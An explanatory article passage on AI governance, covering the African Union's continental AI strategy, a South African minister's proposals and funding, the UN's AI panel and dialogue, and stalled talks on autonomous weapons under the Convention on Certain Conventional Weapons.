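The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, is the main basis for aligning AI rules across African countries. It aims to spread AI's benefits, build skills and infrastructure, reduce risks, attract investment and increase cooperation. It doesn't bind member states, so its effect depends on the national policies that follow, and South Africa's is still unpublished. Nigeria's and Kenya's bills differ enough from South Africa's plan that a company working in all three countries could face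 three sets of rules.

Ngcaba's fourth step is to support builders. More African AI companies would also give African governments more influence over agents, because a company based in Nairobi or Johannesburg answers to local courts.

The R100 million fund Ngcaba proposed in November is worth a few million dollars, while private investment in AI reached $345 billion worldwide in 2025, according to Stanford figures that Geness cites. The fund could rent computing power for some start-ups, but it would hardly change where most agents run.

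### The United Nations and military AI

The UN General Assembly has set up two bodies on AI, a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all 193 member states. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. It cannot make binding rules.

The panel has produced the more tangible result, a first assessment that its 40 experts released just before the Geneva meeting. According to Geness, they warned that AI was "outpacing scientific understanding and government policy" and that most countries lack the expertise to govern the most powerful systems. The first warning supports Ngcaba's premise about speed, but the second is a problem for his preference for frameworks. A government that must keep revising its guidance needs experts permanently, while one that copies a foreign law can rely partly on work done by others.

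Neither body deals with military AI. The closest thing to the treaty Ngcaba mentioned is the work of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Their mandate, which ran to the convention's review conference in November 2026, was to draft elements of a possible "instrument" on autonomous weapons. The mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding, so the experts were preparing for a possible treaty, not yet negotiating one. It also covered only weapons that select and attack targets, which excludes agents that break into computer networks.

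Ngcaba's doubts about the nuclear model are reasonable. Inspectors can weigh uranium and put cameras in enrichment plants, but anyone who obtains an AI model's files can copy them. The same AI model can also find a security flaw to repair or exploit it. Large collections of AI chips are easier to find because they need so much electricity. A treaty could limit them, but it would restrict hospitals and banks along with armies unless inspectors could tell what the chips were being used for.

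The expert group also works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. Willing states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere. In 2017, 122 states adopted a ban on nuclear weapons this way, but no country that has nuclear weapons has joined it.
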